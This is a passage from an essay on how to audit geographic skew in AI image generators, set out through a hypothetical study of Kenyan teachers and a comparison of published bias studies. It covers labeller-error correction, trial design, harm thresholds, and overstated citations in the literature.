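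Labelling adds another error. A generated picture was never taken anywhere, so it has no true location to check. The best available standard is probably a careful panel of people who know both countries. Suppose a cheaper labeller, such as a vision model, catches 90% of the images that the panel calls American (its sensitivity) but also gives that label to 20% of the others (its false-positive rate). If it labels 60% of the images American, the corrected share is

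(0.60 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.57

The correction is small here only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If the panel would call 10% of the images American, the same labeller would report 27%. The correction also widens the margin, because the auditor has to divide the margin by 0.70 too. At an observed 60%, the margin is about ±12.4 points before the correction and ±17.8 after it, so the American share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 75%. Even that range assumes the auditor knows both error rates exactly.

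Labelling more images wouldn't correct a wrong estimate of the labeller's error rate. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models as judges, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A larger sample reduces the effect of random errors, but a labeller that regularly mistakes Canadian streets for American ones will keep doing so. If its false-positive rate were really 40%, an observed share of 60% would mean a true share of only 40%.

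In this example, the lowest plausible share is 39%, which is above the 30% maximum based on the teachers' answers. The auditor can reasonably conclude that the system has a US default for these prompts, but not yet whether this disadvantages the teachers.

### Do teachers and pupils lose anything?

The auditor now randomly divides 120 Kenyan teachers into two groups of 60. One group uses the ordinary system, and the other uses a version that adds "in Kenya" to prompts that name no place. Each teacher makes five pictures for planned lessons, with up to three attempts at each, and says whether each final picture is usable.

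Suppose the teachers get a usable picture for 70% of the tasks on the ordinary system and 85% on the altered one, a gap of 15 points. Results from the same teacher will resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.2, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 24 points.

If the auditor had set a threshold of 10 points, the best estimate would pass it, but part of the range would fall below it. A rule based on the best estimate would require the company to act, while a rule based on the whole range would require more teachers. An auditor who chose between these rules after seeing the result would in effect be choosing the verdict.

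Other teachers should rate the finished pictures without knowing which version made them, because someone who has just made three attempts at a picture may rate it too generously or, out of frustration, too harshly. Separate questions about realism, fit with the lesson and respect for the people shown would avoid the overlap in Basu and colleagues' ratings. The auditor should also recruit beyond Nairobi, since a picture that suits a city school may look foreign to pupils in a pastoral area in the north.

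If the claim extends to pupils, it needs evidence from pupils. The auditor could give half of the classes an arithmetic lesson with a picture of a shop that prices goods in dollars, and the other half the same lesson with prices in shillings. The pupils would then solve the same problems and explain what was happening in the picture. Pupils in one class share a teacher, so the effective sample size depends mainly on the number of classes. With a correlation of 0.15 within classes, 20 classes of 30 pupils provide about as much information as 112 unrelated pupils. Parents would have to agree, and the auditor shouldn't show children pictures that the teachers found demeaning just for the experiment.

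Experiments on viewers have mostly tested beliefs about people at work, so a trial like this would be more direct evidence about settings. But it would cover only one lesson, and a pupil who sees American shops in every lesson for years might be affected in ways a single test can't detect.

The results also allow a rough estimate of severity. If a teacher makes ten pictures a week, a gap of 15 percentage points means 1.5 more failures, and at four minutes per failure the teacher loses six minutes a week. That's a nuisance for each teacher, even if there are 50,000 of them. The harm would be more serious if teachers gave up and used the American picture, and their pupils then did worse.

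The altered version also has drawbacks. It would give the wrong setting to teachers who wanted an American one but hadn't said so. It could also introduce stereotypes, such as the Kenyan wildlife scenes that *Exposing Blindspots* includes among its examples of cultural bias. In an exercise in *Back to the Communities*, the model tended to show children from rich Western countries in varied places such as museums, but it showed children from sub-Saharan Africa disproportionately often at school. A teacher who wanted a picture of a class trip to a museum might therefore get a picture of a classroom instead.

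### What would defeat the claim?

An audit is much more convincing if the auditor says beforehand which results would count against the claim.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Teachers, including new users, name Kenya in nearly every prompt without having learnt to | The default rarely affects them |
| The American share is no higher than teachers want | There is no US default for these prompts |
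| Teachers find the American-looking pictures just as usable | There is a skew but no disadvantage |
| Both versions fail equally often, and the altered one keeps adding wildlife | The default may matter, but removing it this way doesn't help, because flattening replaces it |
| Pupils do equally well with both sets of pictures | The claim about pupils fails, though the claim about teachers may survive |

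A small study that finds no difference doesn't rule out harm. If the gap in usable pictures were 2 points, give or take 15, the default could still be putting teachers at a serious disadvantage. To rule out harm, the range has to exclude any gap large enough to matter, which is another reason to set that threshold before the study.

Suppose the teachers lost no time but objected to lesson after lesson of pictures without a single Kenyan home. The auditor could still argue that leaving them out of the pictures wrongs them, but should present this as a separate claim from the one about disadvantage.

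### How published studies compare

The table scores five studies against the nine requirements. "Partly" covers a wide range, from a brief mention to a serious but incomplete attempt.

| Requirement | Basu and colleagues | Urman and colleagues | *GeoDiv* | *Exposing Blindspots* | *Going PLACES* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of harm | Partly: names risks | Not the aim | Partly | Partly | Yes, image by image |
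| Realistic prompts | No: template | Partly: everyday subjects | No: template | No: template | Partly: own words, but seeking failures |
| Deployed system | Partly | Yes, through the API | No | No | No |
| Defended reference | Partly: residents' surroundings | No | Yes, for wealth | No | Not needed for single images |
| Judgement by people from the place | Yes | No | Partly: a check on the software | Partly: edited images only | Yes, by students |
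| Effect, or argument for a wrong | No | No | No | No | Partly: students' reasons |
| Severity and spread | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cost of remedy | No | No | No | Partly: damage from editing | No |
| Threshold for action | No | No | No | No | No |

*Going PLACES* comes closest to a harm assessment, because people from the regions say what is wrong and why. Urman and colleagues come closest to testing the deployed system, though they used the developer version rather than the public website.

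These scores do not measure quality. Basu and colleagues say they aim only to measure how well images represent places, and their survey does that fairly well. Urman and colleagues leave it to communities to say what a good depiction would contain. *Exposing Blindspots* describes its evaluation as a "diagnostic stress test", not a full model of real use, so it does not need to prescribe what models should depict.

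### When later papers claim more

Problems arise when somebody cites a measurement of skew as evidence of something else. Three of the studies in the table cite the survey by Basu and colleagues, each for a different point:

- Urman and colleagues list it among studies that document "Western-centric defaults". But the survey found no significant difference between the rich West and other countries.
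- *GeoDiv*, which has Basu as one of its lead authors, cites it for "harmful socio-economic and regional biases". The survey found no link with income per person and didn't test for harm.
- *Going PLACES* groups it with work that documents visual stereotypes. The survey asked whether images resembled people's surroundings, which is a different question.

A citation in a list leaves out detail, and none of the three papers depends on its citation of the survey. But a reader who saw only the citations might think the survey had found harmful Western stereotypes.

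A single paper can also claim more than the measurements support. *GeoDiv* describes its low ratings for some countries as "entrenching" stereotypical portrayals. Entrenchment is an effect on viewers or society, but the paper's evidence concerns what the images look like. *Going PLACES* says that earlier benchmarks measure harm and gives CUBE as its main example, but CUBE's own title refers to "cultural competence". A model that can't draw a particular landmark is less competent, but whether that harms anyone depends on who needed the picture.

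Wallach and colleagues recommend publishing every measurement with its definition, instrument and validity checks. A sentence such as "residents of 25 of 27 countries gave these images an average below 3 out of 5 for resemblance to their surroundings" is clumsy, but readers are much less likely to mistake it for a finding about stereotypes or harm.

### Is the bar too high?

A reasonable objection is that almost nobody could meet all nine requirements. The Kenyan audit needs well over a hundred teachers, 20 classes of children and probably most of a year, by which time the company may have replaced the model. The requirements could also favour companies. A firm that doesn't want to fix a default could keep asking for more evidence, and the people with the most to complain about are often least able to pay for a trial.

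Wallach and colleagues answer a milder version of this objection. They accept that careful measurement takes work, but argue that tests that "kind of work" are no longer good enough now that so many people use these systems. They also say the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes, which suggests a better answer. The nine requirements apply to the claim that a skew harms people, and many useful decisions don't depend on that claim.

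A developer needs only a plain measurement of skew to decide whether a new version is more skewed than the last one. Even a mediocre labeller can be good enough for this. If the labeller has the error rates from the Kenyan example and makes the same mistakes on both versions, a true rise of 10 points in the American share would be measured as a rise of 7, which is still the right direction. Using the same nouns for both versions also removes much of the noise from the choice of nouns.

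The same measurement can support several other decisions:

- A developer can trace a skew to the prompt-revision step or the image model and fix the part responsible.
- A company can publish the share of images that appear to come from each country, so that customers know what to expect.
- A publisher in Nairobi can choose the generator that draws more of the settings its textbooks need.
- A researcher who plans to train another model on generated pictures can check the mix of places first.
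- A funder can decide where a full harm assessment would be most worthwhile.

A company doesn't need a trial with schoolchildren to justify a cheap, reversible change, such as adding an optional country setting or offering four pictures set in different places, because little is lost if few people use it.

A skew measurement isn't enough for decisions that impose large burdens or rank one harm against another. A regulator considering a ban on a model, a court asked to award damages, and a safety team deciding whether to work on this problem or on cyberattacks would all need to know who is worse off and by how much. A company that wanted to change the default for every user would need at least the evidence on remedies, because some users would get worse pictures. A small skew doesn't show that a model is harmless either, because a model that depicts each country in the right proportion could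 still give Kenyan teachers only pictures of wildlife.
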